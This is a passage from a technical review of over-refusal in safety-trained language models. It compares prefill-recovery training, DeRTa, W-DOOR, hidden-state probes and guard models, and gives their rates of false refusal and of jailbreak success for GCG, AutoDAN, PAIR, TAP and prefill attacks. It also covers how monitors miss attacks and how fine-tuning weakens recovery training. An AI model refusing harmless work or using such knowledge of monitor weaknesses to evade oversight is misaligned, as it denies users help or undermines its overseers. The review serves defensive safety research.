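Qi and colleagues reported a fall of 2.3 points in the AlpacaEval win rate after what looks like the same training. The choice of tests explains some of the contrast, since AlpacaEval would miss most refusals of the kind OR-Bench detects, but it can't explain all of it. Qi and colleagues' later tests included mathematics, and no score fell by more than 0.4 points. A model that refused half of all word problems would have lost far more, unless the test format suppressed the refusals. The two groups probably ended up with quite different models.

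One likely reason is where the benign answers came from. Qi and colleagues had Llama 2 answer the Alpaca instructions, and described the result as a "utility anchor". The model already gives its own answers a high probability, so training on them mostly preserves its existing behaviour. Xue and colleagues don't describe doing this. If they used Alpaca's original answers, which another model wrote, the benign examples would have shifted Llama 2 towards a new style.

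Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They trained the uncensored Llama 3 by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The resulting model refused no GSM8K problems and only 6.7% of Koala requests, but it still refused 98.5% of hard OR-Bench requests. Staying close to the starting model may therefore prevent refusals of ordinary requests but not of borderline ones.

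The loss function differs as well. In the 2024 recipe, the model is penalised only on the refusal, and the harmful opening serves as context. In Xue and colleagues' formula, the target is the opening and the refusal joined together:

l(x, p ⊕ r)

Here l is the penalty, x the harmful request, p the affirmative opening and r the refusal. Taken literally, the formula trains the model to begin with something like "Sure" and then refuse. The opening is short and contains nothing harmful, whereas Qi and colleagues used up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Many helpful answers begin affirmatively, so a model trained this way might learn to refuse after ordinary openings. The code may differ from the formula.

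The loss is probably not the only cause, because training without any opening did similar damage. After ordinary refusal training with Alpaca, the uncensored Llama 3 refused 95.8% of GSM8K problems, and an uncensored Qwen2.5 refused 30.4%. Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on a similar mixture of Alpaca and refusals, but the effect was much milder, with 59% compliance on OR-Bench. Something else may have made Xue and colleagues' training unusually damaging, perhaps how long it ran or how often it repeated the harmful examples.

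Keyword scoring could exaggerate the refusal rates, but it probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The same rule flagged only 0.2% of the original model's GSM8K answers as refusals, so training must at least have added refusal phrases to half of the answers. The rule doesn't check whether those answers also contained a solution.

None of these explanations has been tested, since neither paper changes one factor while holding the others fixed. Qi and colleagues have published their code, so someone could settle much of the disagreement with fairly little effort by using it to train a model and then testing that model on Xue and colleagues' harmless requests.

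### Other accounts of why refusals spread

Lu and colleagues look at the training process itself. A training step on one request adjusts the model's parameters, and this also changes its answers to other requests. To a first approximation:

ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

The left side is the change in the probability that the model answers request x′ with y after it is trained to answer request x with y. K measures how similar the two requests' gradients are, where a gradient is the direction in which the parameters would move to change the answer. If a harmful request and a harmless one have similar gradients, teaching the model to refuse the first also teaches it to refuse the second.

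They estimated K for 25 harmful, 25 borderline and 25 ordinary requests. K between harmful and borderline requests was high throughout training. Training also affected ordinary requests. While they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of refusing a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10%, although the model kept its general ability. A test that records only whether the model refused could miss a shift like this.

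Their remedy is an extra stage before safety training that pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful and borderline requests. On Llama-3-8B, OR-Bench compliance rose from 59% to 85%, while the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 93% to 91%. Answer quality fell somewhat, with a judge preferring the new model's answers to the baseline's 46% of the time.

Chen and colleagues add a reason why correct examples may not be enough. For each borderline request, they compared the gradient for a helpful answer with the gradient for a refusal. The gradients from harmful training examples were more similar to the refusal gradient, so each training step on a harmful example tends to favour refusing the borderline request, even when the training data also contain the right answer to it. Gradients from different harmful examples are also similar to each other, so their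 effects add up. The proposed fix removes the dominant directions of the harmful gradients from the updates on borderline examples, and separates harmful and borderline requests inside the model.

With this method, Llama-2-7B-Chat's compliance on hard OR-Bench rose from 26.5% to 77.0%. Plain fine-tuning on the same kind of data (500 examples, 100 of them borderline) raised it to 66.0%, so most of the improvement came from including borderline requests with good answers. This agrees with Xue and colleagues' emphasis on the benign data. Some of the examples came from OR-Bench itself, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of request.

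*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) suggests that the wording of a request may matter less than the task it sets. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct harmless tasks on sensitive text, such as translating a dangerous question or judging its sentiment. Refusals of harmful requests shared one direction in the model's activations, and removing that direction cut these refusals from 68% to 20%. It reduced over-refusals less, because the directions for those varied by task. If the same holds during training, benign translation examples might do little to reduce over-refusal in sentiment analysis, and a developer would need to cover each task separately.

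*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, but steering the model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. So even if refusals have several internal causes, adjusting them one at a time may not avoid the trade-off.

These studies mostly cover requests with no prefilled answer. Lu and colleagues analyze only the first token of the answer, so their analysis can't explain why a model would stop partway through a harmless answer.

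### Answers that explain without refusing

The refusal itself can also be written differently. A typical safety answer has a stock phrase ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples, varying which parts of the safety answers they kept. A language model judged the results, and partial refusals of harmless requests did not count as compliance.

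| Llama-3.1-8B, safety answers in training | XSTest safe prompts answered | OKTest (also harmless) answered | AdvBench (harmful) answered | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase and rationale | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Rationale naming the requested action | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

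Leaving out the stock phrase nearly doubled compliance on XSTest and made the model slightly less safe. The harmful and harmless requests here had the same format, so d' is easier to interpret than in Xue and colleagues' results. With XSTest as the harmless set, d' rises from 1.8 to 2.6 against AdvBench and from 1.8 to 2.1 against MaliciousInstruct. The model became less likely to refuse and also somewhat better at separating the two kinds of request. On four sets of jailbreak-style requests, harmful compliance averaged 20% with rationales only and 21% with the full answers.

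The refusal wording was only part of the problem. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!", a phrase unrelated to safety, before every rationale, XSTest compliance fell from 71% to 44%. Compliance was 55% with fifteen different refusal phrases, higher than with one fixed phrase. The model seems to easily associate a repeated opening with risky-sounding words. If Xue and colleagues really trained Llama 2 to produce a stock affirmative opening before each refusal, that could have had a similar effect.

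Another experiment tied refusals to particular words, much as the refusal-trigger account would predict. Kim and Kim added the stock phrase only to answers whose requests contained a chosen keyword, about 51 of the 256. With "shoot" as the keyword, compliance with harmless requests containing it fell from 88% to 72%, but with any other keyword it stayed at 88% or above. The result was less clear for "money", where compliance fell from 60% to 36% when it was the keyword and to 42% when it wasn't, a difference of three requests out of the 50 tested for each word.

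Kim and Kim did not test prefill attacks or combine rationales with prefill-recovery training. A model trained on both could perhaps follow a harmful opening with an explanation of the danger, without apologizing first. Testing this would require a judge that reads the whole answer, because a keyword rule like Xue and colleagues' would count many of these explanations as successful attacks.

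## False refusals over the length of an answer

After prefill-recovery training, a model can break off at any point in its answer, so a longer answer gives it more chances to stop by mistake. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested released recovery-trained versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT on long harmful prefills and on harmless benchmarks. The training made Llama 2 much more robust but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Gemma's robustness improved less, and it seems to have lost little on the harmless benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues also propose a rival defence that monitors the unchanged model as it writes, so they had some reason to look for weaknesses in recovery training.

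### Gemma and Llama 2 side by side

Testing deep prefills requires very long harmful answers, which well-aligned models rarely write. Zhang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests, and its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They gave each tested model the first part of such an answer, up to 2,500 tokens, and searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. A later refusal counted as a failure, and so did a muddled, useless continuation.

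After a 500-token prefill, the original Gemma refused 0% to 1.3% of the time, depending on the set of harmful requests, and the recovery-trained version refused 47.0% to 61.3% of the time. That is a large gain for a model whose training examples switched to a refusal within about the first hundred tokens, but roughly half of the attacks still worked. Zhang and colleagues put the refusal rate for recovery-trained models at this depth at about 40%, lower than any of Gemma's four results, which suggests that Llama 2 did worse.

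The order reversed for attacks that alter the request without prefilling the answer. The table gives success rates on 50 AdvBench requests for GCG and three automated methods that rephrase the request.

| Attack success | Gemma 2, original | Gemma 2, recovery-trained | Llama 2, original | Llama 2, recovery-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 56% | 18% | 72% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 92% | 94% | 58% | 2% |
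| PAIR | 70% | 60% | 18% | 6% |
| TAP | 88% | 78% | 40% | 6% |
| Average | 76.5% | 62.5% | 47.0% | 12.0% |

With 50 requests, two points is one request, so the training made no detectable difference to AutoDAN on Gemma. The averages on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests were similar, falling from 73.8% to 61.3% for Gemma and from 44.0% to 13.2% for Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the two models differ so much. Llama 2 may have been more inclined to refuse before the training, which would give the recovery examples more to build on.

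The recovery-trained Gemma refused 12.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 14.0% for the original, a difference of about three prompts. Its refusal rate rose by no more than half a percentage point on any of seven ordinary benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, programming and knowledge. It refused none of the GSM8K word problems, whereas the Llama 2 that Xue and colleagues trained refused half.

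For Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues report that the extra robustness came with higher over-refusal on XSTest. They show this only as a curve, without printed values, so the size of the increase is hard to state. If refusals rose on both harmful and harmless requests, at least part of Llama 2's large fall in attack success may have come from the model refusing more readily in general.

They also claim more broadly that recovery training substantially increases over-refusal, often to "double-digit rates". Their results for Gemma don't fit this claim. After recovery training, Gemma's only double-digit rate is 12.8% on XSTest, which is lower than the original model's 14.0%. The claim would fit if 12.8% were the increase over the original model, which is how they describe measuring over-refusal for recovery-trained models. Gemma would then have refused 26.8% of XSTest. However, its other scores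 almost match the original's (1.5% for both on SimpleQA, and 0.3% against 0.2% on MMLU), so the scores are probably total refusal rates rather than increases. The double-digit rates may come from Llama 2.

The same appendix has the closest thing so far to a test of harmless prefills. Zhang and colleagues plot refusals on the harmless benchmarks against prefill depth, up to 600 tokens. They report that recovery training raises false refusals and makes them more sensitive to depth. However, these curves also lack printed values, and they don't say whether the tested model or another one wrote the harmless openings.

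### How small error rates add up

Suppose that software checks a harmless answer at regular intervals, and that each check has the same small chance p of stopping it wrongly. If the checks are independent, an answer gets through all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of a false refusal somewhere in the answer is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an answer is checked every 25 tokens and each check has a 0.1% chance (p) of wrongly triggering a refusal, a 1,000-token answer goes through 40 checks and has a 3.9% chance of a false refusal. A 4,000-token answer goes through 160 checks, which raises the chance to 14.8%. To keep it to 1% at that length, each check could be wrong only about once in 16,000.

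A recovery-trained model has no separate checks, but much the same arithmetic applies. At every token it gives some probability to starting a refusal, and the answer survives only if the model never picks one. This probability will differ from token to token, so the product has to use a separate value q for each position:

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

Real checks are unlikely to be independent. The check at token 525 reads nearly the same text as the one at token 500, so a passage that triggers a false alarm at one will often trigger one at the other. False alarms are also much more likely on some subjects than on others. Suppose 1% of harmless answers are about overdose thresholds, each check on these has a 10% chance of a false alarm, and no other answers trigger any. The average is still 0.1% per check, but the monitor now stops only about 1% of answers, whether they are 1,000 or 4,000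 tokens long. Most users would never notice, but a nurse who asks about overdose thresholds would lose nearly every long answer on the subject.

However the checks are related, the total false refusal rate can't exceed n times the average p, which gives 4% and 16% for the two lengths. The formula for independent checks is therefore close to the worst case for a given average. But if false alarms become more common later in an answer, a rate measured on the first few hundred tokens will be too low for the rest.

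Evidence on length comes from separate detectors that check a model's answer as it writes. In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared their own detector with an earlier one, Kelp, on two datasets. On S-Eval, most false alarms from both detectors fell in the longest fifth of the harmless answers, but there was no such regular pattern on WildGuard. Longer answers are checked more times, but they may also go into more sensitive detail, so the number of checks may not be the only cause.

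Garg and colleagues also scored each detector both on the finished answer and on whether it raised an alarm at any token. Kelp's false-alarm rate was higher with the second method in all six combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen3-8B on WildGuard, it rose from 2.6% to 7.5%. The rate for their own detector fell in five of the six. They had trained it on the risk accumulated over the whole answer, using the product formula above, so training penalized it when small risks added up on a harmless answer. The benign data in prefill-recovery training offer a similar safeguard, but few answers to Alpaca instructions run to thousands of tokens, so the safeguard is probably weaker on long answers, where the model has the most chances to refuse by mistake.

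Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait until two tokens in a row are flagged, as Qwen3Guard-Stream does in its strict mode. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) tested Qwen3Guard-Stream among other systems. It is a guard model, a separate language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Neighbouring tokens share almost all of their context, so the improvement must be much smaller than if their errors were independent, when the rule would reduce a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand to one in a million.

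### A probe on the model's hidden states

Zhang and colleagues' own defence doesn't retrain the model. It uses the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each token on the way to choosing the next one. At regular intervals, the serving software makes a side copy of the conversation so far and adds the chat-template marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. It reads the hidden state at that marker in one middle layer, discards the copy and lets the real answer continue. A *linear probe* then turns the hidden state h into a probability:

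P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, which are the only new parameters. Zhang and colleagues used about 600,000 positions from harmful and harmless answers. On held-out examples the probe was more than 99.5% accurate, clearly better than a probe on the last ordinary word. They think this is because safety training taught the model to decide whether to refuse just after this marker, so the marker brings out a judgement that the model otherwise doesn't act on.

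In a simpler version, which they call rethinking, the model continues the side copy for up to 20 tokens, and the software stops the real answer if the continuation contains a refusal. They compared both versions with a prompt that asks the model whether its previous answer was harmful (self-defence) and with two guard models, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3. All the results below are for Gemma, and the two columns on the right are for harmless requests.

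| | Refusal after 500-token harmful prefill | Average attack success, AdvBench | XSTest refused or flagged | MMLU refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0–1.3% | 76.5% | 14.0% | 0.2% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | 62.5% | 12.8% | 0.3% |
| Self-defence prompt | 95.0–99.2% | 0.5% | 20.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.0–94.9% | 9.0% | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 95.6–99.6% | 0.5% | 8.6% | 3.1% |
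| Rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 19.5% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| Linear probe | 99.7–100% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The XSTest column overstates the probe's advantage because it mixes two quantities. For the original and recovery-trained models it counts all refusals, but for the other methods it counts only the answers that a check flagged. The checks don't prevent Gemma's own refusals, so someone using Gemma with the probe would still meet refusals on roughly 14% of XSTest. The fair comparison is between the 0.4% that the probe adds and the drop of about one point from recovery training. Neither method raised false refusals much on Gemma, and the probe gave far better protection.

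The near-perfect prefill results probably overstate how well the probe works. Its harmful training examples came from the same kind of jailbroken GPT model that wrote the harmful prefills. The test requests were new, but the probe could have learned to recognize that model's habits, such as often announcing a comprehensive and detailed guide. The prompt attacks are a better test because the attacked model writes the harmful text itself. The probe still did well on these, but attacks succeeded less often with Granite Guardian on four of the five models tested with AdvBench and on all five with JailbreakBench. So Zhang and colleagues' statement that the probe consistently beats the other baselines is too strong.

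Granite Guardian's lower attack success came with more false alarms. With the AdvBench attacks as the harmful set and XSTest as the harmless one, d' (sensitivity) is about 4.7 for the probe and 3.9 for Granite Guardian, and c (bias) is about 0.3 and −0.6. By these figures, the probe is better at separating harmful answers from harmless ones, and Granite Guardian misses fewer attacks only because it flags more readily. The comparison rests on few errors, though, since 2.0% of 200 attacks is four.

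The probe also had one weaker result on ordinary tasks. It flagged 1.8% of BBH, a set of reasoning problems, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.6%. Nobody knows whether the probe's 0.4% false-alarm rate on XSTest would hold for long answers. If that risk built up evenly and independently over 600 tokens, the greatest depth in the harmless tests, a 4,000-token answer would have a 2.6% chance of a false alarm.

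Results from other groups are mixed. Zibakhsh and colleagues compared a different probe, SingProbe, with the guard model Qwen3Guard-Stream. When both were set to flag at most 5% of safe answers, the guard model caught 84.7% of unsafe answers and the probe caught 71.8%. At a 1% limit, they caught 61.0% and 48.5%. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because SingProbe reads the hidden states of the answer's ordinary tokens, which Zhang and colleagues had found less informative than the inserted marker. Zibakhsh and colleagues ran their comparison on a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and they too were promoting their own method.

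A probe can raise very few false alarms on everyday requests. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives average false-alarm rates of 0.01% and 0.04% for two models answering questions in mathematics, programming, science and general instructions. The test used the highest score anywhere in each answer, so these rates already include any accumulation of false alarms over the answer's length. But such requests seldom touch on sensitive subjects.

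How often a guard model raises false alarms varies a good deal with the kind of text. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 4 flagged 1.3% of XSTest but 13.2% of MMLU, a set of exam questions. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard 4 after every sentence and counted a safe answer as a false alarm if any check flagged it. The false-alarm rate was 4.35% on XSTest and 27.06% on StreamSafe, their own test set, in which the model's reasoning precedes the answer. An operator choosing a guard would learn more from testing it on the product's own traffic than from a single benchmark.

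### Running costs and control of the software

A probe needs little extra time or memory because the model has already done most of the computation. For a 10,000-token answer, Zhang and colleagues measured about 25 milliseconds and 2–3 MB of extra memory per check, compared with nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 MB for a guard model that processes the whole text again. Each check takes about as long as generating one token, so checking every 25 tokens should add around 4% to the generation time.

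Guard models do not have to reread the whole text at each check, but running one alongside the main model still takes a lot of computation. Zibakhsh and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard-Stream added 84–89% to the time per token when it was the same size as the model it monitored. SingProbe added less than 2%. The same small guard would add a smaller percentage to the time per token of a larger main model.

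Zhang and colleagues argue that guard models are so slow that harmful text may reach the user before the guard flags it. Yu and colleagues avoid this by holding back each sentence until the guard has checked it, while the main model writes the next one. In simulations with answers averaging 160 tokens, this added only 36 milliseconds to the user's total wait at ordinary generation speeds. A delay that small is hardly a reason to reject the guard, though it still uses extra computing power.

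Developers can also combine probes with separate classifiers. The production system in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a linear probe in its first stage and combines a probe with a separate classifier in its second. Anthropic measured refusal rates on real traffic in the first week after deployment, which avoids the problem of borderline test sets but doesn't show which refusals were mistaken.

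To use a probe, whoever runs the model must be able to read its hidden states and interrupt its output. A company that rents a model through an API usually can't read the hidden states. Zhang and colleagues could test only the rethinking version on Claude Sonnet 4, where it raised refusals after deep prefills from at most about 15% to at least 90%. They acknowledge that someone running an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the monitor out. Recovery training has the advantage there because it changes the model itself.

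That advantage may not survive ordinary fine-tuning. After only 50 training steps on Alpaca, the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate with a 100-token prefill fell from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that recovery-trained Llama 2 stayed safe after harmless fine-tuning, but they tested it without a prefill. The probe still caught more than 99% of 100-token prefills after 1,000 steps. It did much worse against AutoDAN, whose success rate on Gemma rose from 2% before fine-tuning to 34% after 100 steps and 50% after 500. An operator who fine-tunes a model for its own task would therefore need to retest the probe afterwards and perhaps retrain it.

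## Changing the training objective: DeRTa and W-DOOR

When Qi and colleagues first tried recovery training on Llama 2, they added new examples but kept the ordinary loss function, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Two later methods change the loss. DeRTa trains the model to apologise after every token of a harmful answer. W-DOOR trains refusals and also makes the harmful answer less likely. Both resisted attacks better overall than plain recovery training in the same experiments. DeRTa more than tripled refusals of harmless prompts until its developers added borderline examples. The over-refusal figures for W-DOOR probably mix harmless prompts with harmful ones, so they are a poor measure of how much it increases refusals of harmless prompts.

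### An apology after every token

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) presents Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), first released in July 2024. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 480 of 800 attack prompts, and all but two of those refusals came within the first five tokens. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues think the model has learned to refuse at the start of an answer, so it rarely stops later.

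Their loss has two terms:

L = −E[ log P(r | q, h<k) ] − E[ Σₜ log P("sorry" | q, h<t) ]

Here q is a harmful request, r a refusal and h a harmful answer. The first term is ordinary recovery training, with the harmful answer cut at a random point k anywhere along its length. The second, called *reinforced transition optimization* (RTO), penalises the model at every position t in the harmful answer where "sorry" is not the likely next word.

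One of their examples is the question "How do you rob a bank?", with a harmful answer that begins "To rob a bank". If each word is one token and the random cut falls after the third, the model gets these targets:

| Answer so far | Target in the first term | Target in the second term |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | none | sorry |
| To | none | sorry |
| To rob | none | sorry |
| To rob a | Sorry, I can't provide assistance with that. | sorry |
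| To rob a bank | none | sorry |

As in the 2024 recipe, the harmful words serve only as context. For a harmful answer of 300 tokens, the first term trains the model to switch to a refusal at one position, and the second term at all 300. The second term covers only the word "sorry", so the model has to learn the rest of the refusal from the first term.

The early rows suggest how this training could lead the model to refuse harmless requests. Many harmless answers also begin with "To", so at that point the model can judge the risk only from the request. Because it has learned to apologise at any position in the answer, it could do so whenever a harmless request looks risky.

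The signal may also have been too strong for some models. When Yuan and colleagues trained all the parameters of their smaller models, they applied 95% dropout to the "sorry" token, which presumably means they ignored most of these targets. They didn't use this dropout for the larger models, where they trained only a small set of added parameters.

### What DeRTa gained and what it cost

The training data combined 60,000 general instructions with 3,000 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 generated the refusals, and a Llama 3 model tuned to comply generated the harmful answers. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Mistral base models of several sizes and judged their answers to six attacks by hand. The table shows the results for Llama-3-70B on four of the attacks and the average over all six. Yuan and colleagues devised one of the attacks, CompletingAttack, which omits the chat template.

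| Attack success | CodeAttack | PAIR | AutoDAN | CompletingAttack | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 86.0% | 76.0% | 74.0% | 95.0% | 70.6% |
| With the recovery term | 88.0% | 78.0% | 36.0% | 25.0% | 47.3% |
| With RTO | 28.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| With both (DeRTa) | 21.5% | 24.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

Training with the recovery term alone gives the same results as the test of Qi and colleagues' method, so the table also compares DeRTa with that method. Recovery examples helped a lot when the chat template was missing but did nothing against CodeAttack. Most of the further improvement came from RTO.

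A model that apologises late may already have given harmful information. Yuan and colleagues therefore recounted the failures, including any answer that contained a harmful step. The average failure rate rose only to 9.5%, so the model usually stopped before reaching the harmful part. In an example from their 2024 preprint, it agrees to help open a fake bank account and apologises in the next sentence.

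They ran only one prefill test, using a prefill designed to get around the word "sorry", and the model stayed safe on every request. They don't report a success rate for ordinary harmful prefills of different lengths, so their prefill results can't be compared with the Llama 2 results.

Llama-3-70B had nearly the same general ability after DeRTa as after ordinary safety training. It scored 77.6% rather than 78.6% on GSM8K and 96.3% rather than 97.0% on AlpacaEval, and its MMLU score was 0.2 points higher. The losses were larger when DeRTa was applied to Meta's finished Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which fell from 91.6% to 89.0% on GSM8K and from 97.8% to 94.3% on AlpacaEval. That model wasn't also fine-tuned on the same general data without DeRTa, so the general data could be responsible for the drop.

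Over-refusal was a much bigger problem than the loss of about half a point in average helpfulness. The same DeRTa model refused 64.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 18.8% after ordinary safety training. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data reduced this to 18.0%. The table applies the signal-detection formulas to these results, counting every failed attack as a refusal.

| Llama-3-70B | Average attack success | XSTest refused | d' | c |
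|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 70.6% | 18.8% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| DeRTa | 8.8% | 64.0% | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| DeRTa with XSTest examples | 13.2% | 18.0% | 2.0 | −0.1 |

DeRTa alone made the model somewhat better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and far more likely to refuse in general. Adding the borderline examples reversed much of that increase in refusals but raised attack success by 4.4 points. The d' values are useful only for comparing the rows, because the attacks disguise only the harmful requests.

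Yuan and colleagues say they effectively mitigated over-refusal, which seems optimistic. They tested on the XSTest prompts held out from training, which closely resemble the training prompts. If all 200 training examples were safe prompts, only 50 safe prompts remained for testing, and the 18.0% refusal rate represents nine refusals. The true rate could then be from about 10% to 30%. A similar fix by Lu and colleagues helped one model on OR-Bench but not another. Testing the DeRTa fix on OR-Bench would have shown whether it works on unfamiliar prompts.

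The results also don't show how often DeRTa breaks off a harmless answer. Yuan and colleagues recorded the position of refusals only in answers to attacks. More than half of those refusals came after the start, and in models trained with RTO, 22.3% of responses contained one beyond the 30th token. They give no positions for XSTest, so the 64.0% could include many answers that began well. The GSM8K and AlpacaEval scores are some indirect evidence that DeRTa rarely breaks off answers to everyday questions, since a broken-off solution would usually lose the point, but they don't cover other kinds of harmless question.

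### Refusing and unlearning at the same time

DOOR (Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal) grew out of a criticism of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of good and bad answers. DPO rewards the model for increasing the ratio of the good answer's probability to the bad answer's, relative to the starting model. If training halves the probability of a refusal but cuts the harmful answer's probability to a thousandth of what it was, the loss improves even though the model is now less likely to refuse. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that DPO made refusals after a harmful opening less likely than they were in the original model. DPO's training signal also fades once the ratio has grown large, even if the model hasn't properly learned to refuse.

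DOOR therefore trains the two things separately. Leaving out constant factors, its loss is:

−log π(r | x, h<k) − log σ( −β · log( π(h | x) / π₀(h | x) ) )

π is the model being trained, π₀ the original model, x the request, r the refusal and h the harmful answer. The first term is recovery training again. The second is an *unlearning* term, which penalises the model for giving the harmful answer a high probability. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the penalty responds. With β at 1, the penalty is 0.69 when the harmful answer is as likely as it was originally, and about 0.001 when it is a thousand times less likely. Once the model has mostly unlearned an answer, training stops pushing, which limits the damage to everything else it knows.

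W-DOOR adds weights to the refusal term, because some words in a refusal matter more than others. The weight on each refusal token rₜ is:

wₜ = ( π*(rₜ) / π₀(rₜ) )^(1/τ)

Both probabilities are for the token in its context, after the harmful opening and the earlier part of the refusal. π* is a safety-tuned model that stands in for an ideal one, and τ was 5 in the main results. If the safety-tuned model gives "cannot" a 50% chance where the original model gives it 0.01%, the ratio is 5,000 and the weight is about 5.5. A word with the same probability under both models gets a weight of 1. Training therefore concentrates on the words that turn the answer into a refusal. Zhao and colleagues saw this pattern when they inspected the weights, but they also saw a fair amount of noise.

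They trained on 400 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, and added a term to the training objective, using 400 Alpaca examples, that was meant to preserve general ability. Each table cell gives the result for Llama-3-8B first and Gemma-2-2B second. The recovery row shows ordinary fine-tuning following Qi and colleagues. Multi-turn attacks spread the request over several messages.

| | Prefill attack success | GCG | Multi-turn | HellaSwag accuracy | XSTest refused |
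|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% / 34.6% | 30.7% / 19.0% | 52.1% / 55.4% | 57.7% / 53.6% | 40.9% / 42.2% |
| Recovery training | 7.1% / 1.0% | 14.3% / 15.6% | 51.1% / 50.5% | 56.4% / 51.3% | 39.6% / 40.0% |
| DPO | 21.0% / 6.0% | 13.3% / 14.8% | 52.1% / 44.6% | 56.4% / 47.8% | 45.6% / 43.8% |
| DOOR | 5.5% / 0.9% | 9.3% / 10.6% | 48.9% / 52.5% | 56.5% / 50.4% | 40.7% / 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% / 0.5% | 9.3% / 10.3% | 44.7% / 34.7% | 57.3% / 50.7% | 44.0% / 44.0% |

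Plain recovery training had already stopped most of the prefill attacks, so the new loss could add little there. Its advantage is clearer against GCG and, with the weights, against multi-turn attacks. W-DOOR almost preserved Llama's score on HellaSwag and lowered Gemma's by 2.9 points. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the best ending for a short passage. It can detect some loss of common sense, but it's a poor test of whether the model refuses or stops halfway.

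### An over-refusal rate that doesn't fit the test

A 40.9% refusal rate on safe prompts would be surprisingly high for an unmodified Llama-3-8B. *FalseReject* (2025) reports a rate of 8.8% on XSTest for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two groups used different judges, but that seems unlikely to explain a 32-point gap.

Zhao and colleagues describe their test set as 350 safe XSTest queries, whereas XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The printed rates fit neither number. No whole number of refusals out of 250 gives 40.9%, and none out of 350 gives 39.6%. Every rate in the column does match a whole number out of 450, the size of the full XSTest with its unsafe prompts included. It looks as if they counted refusals over the whole set. (DOOR and W-DOOR also have identical rates for two quite different models, which could be chance or a copying error.)

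If so, the column doesn't measure over-refusal. A perfect model would refuse all 200 unsafe prompts and nothing else, for a rate of 44.4%. W-DOOR's 44.0% is 198 refusals, 14 more than the original Llama made. The extra refusals could be of safe prompts or of unsafe ones that the original answered. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) avoids this problem by reporting safe and unsafe prompts separately. Its baseline model refused 17.2% of the safe prompts and 89.0% of the unsafe ones.

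Zhao and colleagues treat the higher rate as a real loss of helpfulness, and their explanation is worth considering even if it isn't one. The harmful openings in their training data have random lengths, so a short one may contain nothing harmful yet, and the model is then trained to refuse after ordinary text. They suggest choosing the openings more carefully. DeRTa's loss trains this behavior even more strongly, since it sets "sorry" as the target from the first word on. Harmless prefills would be the obvious way to test the explanation, but Zhao and colleagues don't report trying any or checking whether harmless answers break off partway through.

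### Whether the trade-off disappears with longer training

Zhao and colleagues also measured each model after each of ten epochs, or passes through the training data. Most of the improvement in resistance to prefills came in the first epoch. With further training, the XSTest refusal rate often fell while prefill attack success stayed low or fell slightly. For W-DOOR, both fell together. They infer that there is "no clear trade-off" between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, and that longer training may help a model distinguish them.

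The plots support the narrower claim that, in these training runs and on these tests, later versions were often better on both measures than earlier ones. W-DOOR still finished with a higher XSTest refusal rate than the original model, so the rate must have been even higher earlier in the run. Some of the later improvement therefore reversed an increase that the training had caused. Among the finished models, W-DOOR was the most resistant to prefills, but it refused more of XSTest than the model given plain recovery training.

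The doubt about the test set also applies here, because a falling refusal rate over all 450 prompts could mean fewer mistaken refusals or more answers to unsafe questions. Above 44.4%, the model must be refusing at least some safe prompts, so a fall from that range is more likely to be a real improvement.

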